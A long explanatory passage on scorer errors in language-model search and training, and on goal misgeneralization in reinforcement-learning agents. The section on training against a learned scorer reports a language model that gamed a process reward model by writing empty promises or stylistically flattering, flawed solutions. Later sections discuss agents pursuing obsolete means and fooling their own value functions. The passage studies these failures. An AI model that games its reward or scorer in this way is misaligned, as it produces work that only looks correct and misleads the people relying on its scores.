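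| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the value model, the loss at 32 solutions rose steadily with difficulty. Leaving Level 4 out of training increased the loss on that level by 6.5 points, and leaving out Level 5 increased the loss there by 8.9 points. The loss was larger overall with the process reward model, but leaving out a level changed it little. Yu and colleagues note that the process reward model's training data was noisy and lacked some labels, which may explain part of its poor performance.

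The held-out results fit the idea that scorers fail on unfamiliar problems, but they don't isolate that cause. The researchers also trained the language model without the held-out level, so the problems were unfamiliar to both the scorer and the language model. The effect was smaller for the process reward model, which makes it hard to generalize about learned scorers.

### Where the searches failed

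To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined value-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They had the language model complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the candidate as valid if any completion reached the right answer. Depending on the model and problems, 77% to 89% of the failed searches discarded every valid candidate at some step. The other searches failed because the language model hadn't written a valid candidate.

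These figures measure misranking and pruning, but they don't show whether the value model rated dead ends too high or good candidates too low. The definition of "valid" also includes candidates that are unlikely to succeed. A candidate with a 5% chance of success per completion has about a 56% chance of being counted as valid after 16 completions.

The search worked better when it relied less on the scores. Instead of always keeping the top eight candidates, the researchers tried choosing at random, favoring those with higher scores. At the most random setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be chosen than one with a score of 0, yet the search kept a valid candidate more often than when it always kept the top eight. The improvement was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both held-out levels.

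This result is surprising because the scorer greatly improved coverage when the search produced only one solution. One likely reason is that the top eight candidates often resemble one another, so the value model can be wrong about all of them at once, while eight random candidates vary more. The test covered individual selection steps, so it doesn't show how much complete searches would improve. Yu and colleagues also didn't test larger value models or more training data, either of which might reduce the problem.

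### Keeping uncertain candidates

If the value model is least reliable on unfamiliar text, the search could give unfamiliar candidates more of a chance. The same researchers tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025). Their model produces a range of plausible values for each partial solution. It works like an ensemble of ten value models that share every layer except the last:

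value = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ.

Here x is the language model's internal representation of the text, x·b is the ordinary estimate, and ζ is a list of ten random numbers. W₀ contains fixed random weights and works like the random prior functions described earlier. W contains trained weights. Training makes them cancel the effect of W₀ on familiar text, so the values should vary more on unfamiliar text.

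The search chooses candidates using a form of Thompson sampling. It draws one ζ, computes a value for every candidate and keeps the one with the highest value, then repeats with new draws until it has b different candidates. A good but unfamiliar candidate can therefore sometimes be chosen over a dead end with a higher estimate, which could not happen if candidates were ranked by their estimates alone.

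Uncertainty counts in a candidate's favor here, whereas offline reinforcement learning algorithms subtract a penalty for it. Optimism is less harmful in a text search because keeping a bad candidate wastes some computation but doesn't commit the system to a bad action.

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. The table gives coverage in per cent.

| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value-guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
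|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

With 16 solutions, the new method recovered nearly all the coverage that ordinary search had lost, but it only matched the result of using no scorer. With 8, it did better than both ordinary search and using no scorer. With 1, it did worse than ordinary search, because choosing at random sometimes skips the candidate with the best estimate.

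The search's performance depended heavily on how it used the uncertainty. When Yu and colleagues added the standard deviation to each estimate and kept the highest totals, the search performed worse than ordinary search. They also describe the method as ineffective on MATH, where the value estimates were poor. As with other ensembles, the estimates can agree closely and still be wrong.

### Choosing whole answers

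A developer can avoid early pruning by letting the language model finish every solution before choosing one. In best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and a scorer picks the one it scores highest. Scoring errors can still lead to a wrong choice, but they can't stop the model from finishing a correct answer.

Best-of-N also gives the scorer's errors less influence than step-by-step search does. Choosing the best of 64 complete answers makes any given answer at most 64 times as likely as it would be without the scorer. Choosing the best of eight candidates at each of ten steps can make a given solution up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. Step-by-step search can therefore select a solution that the language model would almost never write but that scores highly at every step.

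The mathematics of noisy maxima also applies to each step. Suppose only one candidate can lead to the right answer, and its true score exceeds those of the dead ends by two standard deviations of the noise in each score. The chance that at least one dead end scores higher than the good candidate is about 29% with seven dead ends and about 62% with 63. Extra candidates cause this harm only if most of them are dead ends, which is more likely on hard problems.

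*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) develops this argument for process reward models. It shows that dead ends become more likely to receive falsely high scores as solutions grow longer. Its remedy keeps a set of candidates that balances high scores against variety, so that similar candidates with the same scoring error are less likely to fill the whole set. The method needs no retraining. It matched or beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 tests and improved on ordinary guided search by an average of 17–35%.

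The theory assumes that scores become more accurate as a solution nears its end. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that they became less reliable as the reasoning grew longer. In its experiments, tree searches didn't outperform best-of-N, although they generated considerably more text. Searches that treated every intermediate score as accurate did significantly worse. The tree search with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions.

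Other results favour step-by-step guidance. Liu and colleagues collect earlier experiments on MATH in which beam search with a process reward model beat best-of-N with a model that scores whole answers. With a 9-billion-parameter model, for example, the margin was about 55% to 45%. Because the scorer and the search method both differ in that comparison, it doesn't show which one produced the gain.

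### Searches that succeed

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) compared learned scorers on data-analysis tasks as the budget for beam search grew. With a scorer trained for data analysis, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.0% and then 38.9%. With a large scorer trained for mathematics, it fell from 33.6% to 30.9% and then rose to 32.4%. The paper attributes the decline to the search exploiting errors in the scores. The differences are small and the decline partly reversed, but the pattern is what we would expect when a scorer rates work unlike its training data.

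*KARL* (2026) describes a language-model agent that answers factual questions by searching documents. Its developers trained a value model on the agent's own attempts and used it to guide many searches in parallel. When they combined the answers by vote, weighting the votes by the value model's scores worked better than counting them equally, so the scores contained useful information. Picking the answer with the highest score worked less well.

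Suppose three searches return "Lisbon", with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and one returns "Porto", with a score of 0.9. Best-of-N picks Porto because it has the highest single score, while weighted voting adds the scores for each answer and picks Lisbon by 1.6 to 0.9. A single false value therefore has less influence when several other searches agree on a different answer. Voting works only for short answers that a program can match, so it wouldn't help in choosing between two long proofs.

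Having more answers to choose from can make checking easier. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write up to 200 complete answers to each question and check each one repeatedly. When at least one answer was correct, the model chose correctly more often as the number of answers grew. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a well-written correct solution, which is easier to check than a sloppy one.

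In one competition problem, only one of the 200 answers was correct. It scored 98%, while the most common wrong answer, which appeared 124 times, scored 36%. Across all 15 problems, this method solved 8, and taking the most common answer solved 4. The test was small and run only once, but it shows that a scorer can sometimes pick out the correct answer from a large number of candidates. The model could check complete arguments here, whereas a value model has to predict how an unfinished one will turn out.

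Searches can also recover from misrankings if they don't discard candidates permanently. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes a method that can backtrack to an earlier point in the text and try another continuation. In the jacket example, such a search could return to the start after its first steps failed to lead to a solution. Backtracking takes more computation, and the search leaves a bad path only if the scores along it eventually fall.

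### Training with and without a critic

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. A learned scorer can supply the reward for this training, or it can act as a critic that predicts the reward, so that the algorithm can calculate whether an answer did better than expected.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method for language models, uses a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the language model writes eight answers, and a checker gives two of them a reward of 1 and the other six 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answers +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and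 the wrong ones less likely.

This calculation doesn't estimate the value of partial solutions, so a critic's extrapolation errors can't affect it. It is also less precise, because every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, even those in mistakes the model later corrected. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Liu and colleagues report that GRPO has become widely used for training in mathematical reasoning, partly because removing the critic saves a lot of memory. They cite DeepSeek-R1, an openly documented reasoning model, as evidence that rewards for final answers alone can be enough. But VAPO, a newer version of PPO, keeps the critic, trains it in advance, and uses it to assign credit more precisely within long solutions. The survey covers published research, so it doesn't establish which methods developers of the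 leading commercial models use.

"Critic-free" also doesn't mean free of learned scorers, because the choice of reward is separate:

| | A checker supplies the reward | A learned scorer supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | GRPO on problems with known answers | GRPO with a process reward model |
| Critic | PPO on problems with known answers | PPO with a model of human preferences |

### Training against a learned scorer

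A language model trained without a critic can still exploit errors in a learned reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They summarise the results as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the results differed between the two reward models they used.

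| Scorer that supplied the reward | Score during training | Accuracy | What the language model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence promising to solve the problem |

The Qwen scorer checks for the first wrong step, and a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps. A sentence with no mathematics in it received full marks because it contains no wrong step, and scoring for correctness does not penalise a lack of progress.

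The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of success, so it should have rated an empty answer lower. The language model also learned to raise its score through wording. When the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The model had scored 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Before any such training, rewording ordinary solutions usually changed a larger Skywork model's scores by less than 0.1. The scorer's sensitivity to style became important only after training produced wording that exploited it.

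These experiments used a very small language model that solved only 3–4% of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The results show that scores can rise without accuracy improving, but not how a stronger model would behave on problems it can solve.

They also can't be used to predict how often search will fail. Search chooses among texts the current language model writes, which limits how far it can move towards text the scorer overrates. Training can keep moving the language model in that direction for thousands of updates. As Pan and colleagues note, the scorer then rates text increasingly far from its training data. The process resembles training an actor against a frozen critic, with no correction from the true reward.

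A final-answer checker provides that correction. Some methods that Liu and colleagues describe use the process reward only to compare answers the checker has already accepted. Under this rule, a model gets no reward for an empty sentence, however highly the scorer rates it. The rule works only on problems with known answers, so it can't help when a model is searching for the answer to a new question.

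## What this implies for instrumental value in novel situations

An agent that learned to collect keys and open chests enters a room with keys but no chests, and collects the keys anyway. Extrapolation error could explain this, but so could two other causes that need different remedies.

### Keys without chests

Suppose that in training the agent earns a reward of 10 by taking a key, walking to a chest and opening it, with no reward for the first two moves. At the start it can instead leave by an exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, but taking a key locks the exit. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the key is worth 8.1 and holding it is worth 9, as in the chain from A to B to C. In the room without chests, leaving is still worth 1, but taking a key is worth nothing.

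The agent may take the key because of an arbitrary false value. In a room unlike the training data, the network might output 6 for taking a key, but it could just as easily have output 6 for touching a wall, because the value is unrelated to what keys led to during training.

The high estimate may instead come from instrumental value that the network extends to similar situations. Taking a key was worth 8.1 in the training mazes, so the network outputs about 8.1 for taking any key, including one in a room without chests. This is also an extrapolation error in the broad sense, since the data don't cover such rooms. But the estimate was correct where the agent learned it, and someone who knew the agent's history could predict what it would overrate.

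Finally, the agent may collect keys as an end in themselves. In that case, it keeps collecting them even after it has learned that they lead to nothing and has had the chance to act on that knowledge.

### Telling the explanations apart

Retraining with new random weights won't reliably expose an arbitrary false value, because networks with the same design can make the same errors. A better test is to train a control agent in the same mazes but with chests that open without a key. If the control agent also goes for keys in the new room, the keys' usefulness in training is probably not the cause of this behavior.

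Psychologists use a devaluation test to distinguish habits from actions aimed at an outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by feeding the rat until it is full, and returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. A rat that presses less is responding to the food's current value, while one that presses as before is acting from habit.

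To test the key agent, an experimenter would place it beside a chest, already holding a key, and let it learn that opening chests no longer gives a reward. The agent would not pick up any keys during this stage. The experimenter would then switch off learning, return the agent to the start of an ordinary maze, and let it choose between a key and the exit.

An agent that plans with an accurate model predicts that the key leads to an empty chest, so it takes the exit. An agent with a table of cached values takes the key instead. It has lowered the value of opening a chest from 10 to 0, but its table still lists a value of 8.1 for taking a key because it hasn't taken one since the chests changed.

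Taking the key here may therefore reflect only an outdated estimate, so the experimenter has to turn learning back on. If each update replaces the old estimate with its target, the first wasted trip lowers the value of holding a key to 0. The second lowers the value of taking a key to 0, and the agent then chooses the exit. If an agent keeps taking keys long after that, even though it misses the reward at the exit each time, it has come to value keys as an end in themselves.

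| Test | Arbitrary false value | Value extended by resemblance | Key as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a control agent whose chests need no key | It may go for keys too | It ignores keys | Depends on what made keys an end |
| Let a planning agent learn that chests are empty | No predictable effect | It stops taking keys | It continues |
| Let the agent learn from wasted trips | It stops | It stops | It continues |

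The devaluation test works only on an agent that can take in new information. A frozen network without memory will behave exactly as it did before the devaluation, so its continued pursuit of keys doesn't show that keys are an end in themselves.

### From a false value to misdirected pursuit

The argument that extrapolation error leads agents to pursue useless things has five premises:

1. The agent's network gives values to actions and states that its data don't cover.
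2. Some of those values are much too high.
3. The agent chooses actions for their high values, or runs a policy that learned to do so.
4. The false values lead it consistently towards the same thing.
5. Nothing corrects them before the pursuit does harm.

If all five premises hold, the agent will work towards something useless. Concluding that it will pursue an old means, such as keys, also requires assuming that the highest false values fall on things that were useful in training. The experiments on offline learning directly support the first two premises. Whether the other three hold depends on the system, and the step from overrated single actions to sustained pursuit is an inference.

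Maximisation strengthens the argument because the agent goes for whatever has the highest estimated value, so even rare false values can mislead it. Suppose a new room contains 50 things the agent could go for, and each has a 2% chance of a false value higher than the exit's. If these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one thing outranks the exit and the agent goes for something else. An agent that is still learning would soon correct the mistake, but one that has stopped learning would repeat it on every visit.

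One reply is that random errors don't produce sustained pursuit of a goal. To reach a key ten steps away, the agent has to prefer it at each step. If it has an independent 80% chance of doing so each time, it completes the walk only about 11% of the time. On the other attempts it changes direction, and such confused behavior is usually less dangerous than persistently pursuing the wrong goal.

But errors at neighbouring states aren't independent. Bootstrapping can spread a false value back through the recorded states, so that values rise towards the overrated action. This doesn't happen for an unvisited room, because training doesn't use its values. The argument therefore seems stronger for untried actions in familiar places than for entirely unfamiliar places. This follows from how the updates work, but the experiments on value learning didn't test whether it holds for what agents pursue.

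Pessimistic offline methods, which lower values outside the data, remove many falsely high values and can keep an agent on familiar behaviour even when the rewards it was trained on are wrong. However, they may do little when an agent values a useless key because it resembles keys that were useful before. If a room contains such a key and an unfamiliar lever worth 5, a pessimistic agent will tend to choose the key. This suggests, though only by inference, that pessimism would suppress arbitrary false values but not those based on resemblance.

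Many deployed agents consult no critic at all, which removes the most direct route from a false value to an action.

An agent that plans can check whether a key will be useful if it looks far enough ahead. If it looks one move ahead and then reads the cached value of holding a key, it still values taking the key at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If it looks three moves ahead with an accurate model, it finds no chest and takes the exit. But a model trained only on mazes with chests might predict a chest where there is none, and KataGo's defeats show that even a deep search can end before it reaches the outcome that matters.

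Planning can even make a false value more harmful. If one distant state has a false cached value, a competent planner can find a route to it through rooms where every other value is right. Without planning, the values along the route would also have to be wrong, in a consistent way, to lead the agent there.

### Experiments with surplus keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment very close to the key example. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it for each chest it opened but not for collecting keys. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

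The agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward.

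An arbitrary false value explains this behaviour poorly, because it was consistent across training runs with different random seeds and centred on the objects that had been scarce and useful in training. The attraction to pictures of keys also suggests that resemblance to those objects played a part. Comparison with a control agent whose chests needed no key would have strengthened this inference.

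The experiment can't show whether the agent had come to value keys for their own sake. It had no memory and was no longer learning, so it could not have learned that the surplus keys were useless. Training also gave it little reason to leave a key behind, because keys were scarce and each one was worth collecting. Even in the test mazes, the training objective penalized detours only lightly. With a discount factor of 0.999, reaching a chest 100 steps later reduced its value by only about 10%.

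*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar environment to distinguish two goals, one that rewards only chests and one that also rewards keys. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent behaves in much the same way under either goal. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the behavior differs because an agent rewarded for keys makes long detours to collect them all. Training only on levels with few keys therefore gives the agent little evidence about which goal its designers intended.

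Adding the missing cases to training can help a great deal. In CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to a coin, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach a coin anywhere in it.

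Such a remedy requires the designer to know which two things to separate. The designer of a game about keys can easily think of keys without chests, but similar cases are harder to anticipate for a more general agent that learns to use thousands of means to its goals.

### What the critic valued and what the actor did

Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun agent's critic's value estimates on 950 images from different points in a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to associate high value with the end of the level, where the coin had been during training.

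The actor seems to have learned to move right, and the critic to value being next to the wall at the end of the level. The researchers let the agent pass through this wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The difference is possible because the agent was trained with PPO, which uses the critic only during training. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. The result supports the reply about agents that act without using a critic, although it comes from one game and one kind of agent. The result doesn't apply to systems that use a critic to rank actions as they run.

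Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether an agent's behaviour in a new setting is goal-directed or merely confused. They compare how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent follows a fixed rule for responding to the square in front of it. For paths that led to a goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative logarithms of these probabilities were 14.1 and 30, which makes the paths about 8 million times as probable under goal-seeking. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which favours the fixed rule.

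The researchers used scripts to generate those paths in a simple grid, so the test shows that the measure works but not how trained agents behave. The measure also becomes impractical to calculate in large environments. Still, it addresses the weakest premise in the argument from extrapolation error, which is that false values produce consistent pursuit.

### Preferences across 108 agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how consistent such preferences are. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single object, and others on one object and then another. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each tested on 276 pairs of objects, most of them new to it, for 100 episodes per pair.

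Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, much as chess ratings score players, so that the difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent chooses one over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. A single list of scores could not have predicted erratic choices so well.

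The preferences also reflected the agents' training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, and agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern as a group. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Resemblance clearly matters, but which kind of resemblance matters most can depend on the network and the objects.

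Brown and Young explain the pattern with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 1, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training so far | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
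| Red cross, then blue cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

After the first stage, a red diamond has a value of 0.5 because it resembles a rewarded object, although the agent has never earned anything from a red diamond. In the second stage, the blue cross starts at 0.5 because it is a cross, so training adds only 0.5, split between its two features. Blue ends up at 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have reached without the earlier training. Red stays at 0.5 because no red object appears in this stage.

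The full model lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. With 57 fitted numbers shared by 298 agents, it had an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier training matters. The order of the stages mattered much less overall: a version that ignored it had an error of 0.153.

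These results count against the claim that behaviour must become incoherent outside the training data. They give less support to the claim that novelty itself attracts agents. On average, objects scored lower than reaching nothing, so the agents usually left unfamiliar objects alone. Agents trained on more features pursued more objects.

In the two-stage training that produced persistent early preferences, the second stage contained only the new goal, so agents had no chance to learn that the old one had become worthless. The result therefore doesn't show that agents treat an old goal as an end after learning that it no longer gives reward. The objects were also rewarded goals from the start, never means to something else, so applying the result to keys is an inference. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, always with PPO and in mazes, and say that methods such as DQN, which choose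 actions by their estimated values, still need testing.

### When the reward pays for the key

A means most clearly becomes an end when the reward function rewards it directly. An agent that accurately estimates the instrumental value of keys doesn't hoard them. Holding a key is worth 9 because a chest follows, and waiting one step would be worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent goes to the chest. But if a designer mistakes that value for a reward and gives the agent 9 for every step it holds a key, waiting forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The agent then does better by keeping the key, because opening the chest gives 10 only once and uses up the key.

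Marklund and colleagues show that a much smaller reward can have the same effect. In their three-state example, the common state gives a reward of 0, the middle state −1 and the final state M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε at each step, then passes through the other two states and returns.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/30, a full round lasts 32 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.59 per step. If the reward function assigns the middle state 1 instead of −1, completing rounds appears to earn 21 per 32 steps, or about 0.66 per step, but staying in the middle state appears to earn 1 per step. The best policy under these rewards is to stay there, where the true reward is −1 per step.

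The result depends on how hard it is to revisit the large reward. With ε = 1/15, completing rounds appears to earn about 1.24 per step, so the agent moves on even with the wrong reward function. For M = 20, the agent's behavior switches at ε = 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version in which the reward function mixes true reward and value. The best policy under the mixture stays in the middle state, however small the share of value, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a 10% share, their proof guarantees this when M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30. Their proofs of this misalignment cover only the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

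Such mixtures can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one where the agent picks up a key because a chest comes next. Standard methods assume that people judge only the rewards within each clip, so these methods assign reward to the key itself. If people compare single moves from the same state and judge them by their true values, the learned reward differs from the value function only by a constant.

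Something similar happened in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. Climbing the ladder was a step towards a key, and the learned reward rose as the agent climbed. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for people with compulsions such as repeated handwashing. If its reward function gives reward for short periods of abstaining, which are a step towards a cure, the therapist may keep prompting patients to abstain briefly and never move on to the longer periods that a cure requires.

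In all these cases, the mistake is in the reward, not the critic. A critic could predict the learned reward perfectly and the agent would still stay on the ladder. Neither pessimism, more data on untried actions, nor further practice with the same rewards would help. In a devaluation test, the agent would keep collecting keys after learning that the chests were empty, because it would still receive a reward for each key.

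One possible correction is to reward an action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Walking on with a key has an advantage of 9 − 9 = 0, while waiting has an advantage of 8.1 − 9 = −0.9, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier research showing that rewarding exact advantages preserves the best policies, but that agents did poorly in several environments when a learned reward only approximated the advantages.

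### Whether agents look for their own errors

AI alignment researchers disagree about what learned values imply for agents that plan. Some expect future agents to combine a planner with a value function that keeps learning. Such an agent could assign a value to any idea in its model of the world, including "having a key". At first, it might take a key because it predicts a sequence ending at a chest. After many repetitions, it might take keys because of their cached value, without predicting the chest. It could then make elaborate plans to get a key because of a value that was originally instrumental.

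Continued learning would correct this value if rewards kept arriving and the learning process attributed the error to the right idea. A wasted trip might lower the value of keys in general, or only of keys in that room. Average accuracy is also a weak standard for such an agent, because a planner compares many possible futures. A value function that is right about nearly all of them but greatly overestimates one can still lead the agent to choose that one.

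Other researchers object to treating the critic, or the reward, as a description of what a trained agent pursues. They see both as tools for adjusting the policy during training, and argue that the trained agent may not seek high values at all. An agent that has learned to approach keys will do that rather than look for an odd pattern on the wall that the critic would rate at 50. The CoinRun agent that walked past what its critic rated highest fits this view.

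Some respond that a policy can behave as if it maximised a value function even if no part of the network computes one. This is true but predicts little on its own, because many value functions fit the same training behaviour, including one that favours keys and one that favours the bottom-left corner of any room without chests. Predicting what the agent will do also requires knowing which features its training made important, which Brown and Young's model is meant to identify.

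An agent has a reason to seek out things that fool its own value function if it ranks plans by the score it expects that function to give later. Suppose it predicts that a convincing picture of a chest would later make its value function output 10. A plan that leads to the picture is then worth 10 before discounting. If the agent instead judges the predicted outcome with its present values, and those values distinguish a picture from a chest, the plan is worth nothing.

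An agent of the first design can still misjudge a picture if its present values don't distinguish it from a chest. A system can also end up with its own errors without aiming to fool itself, because choosing the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high.
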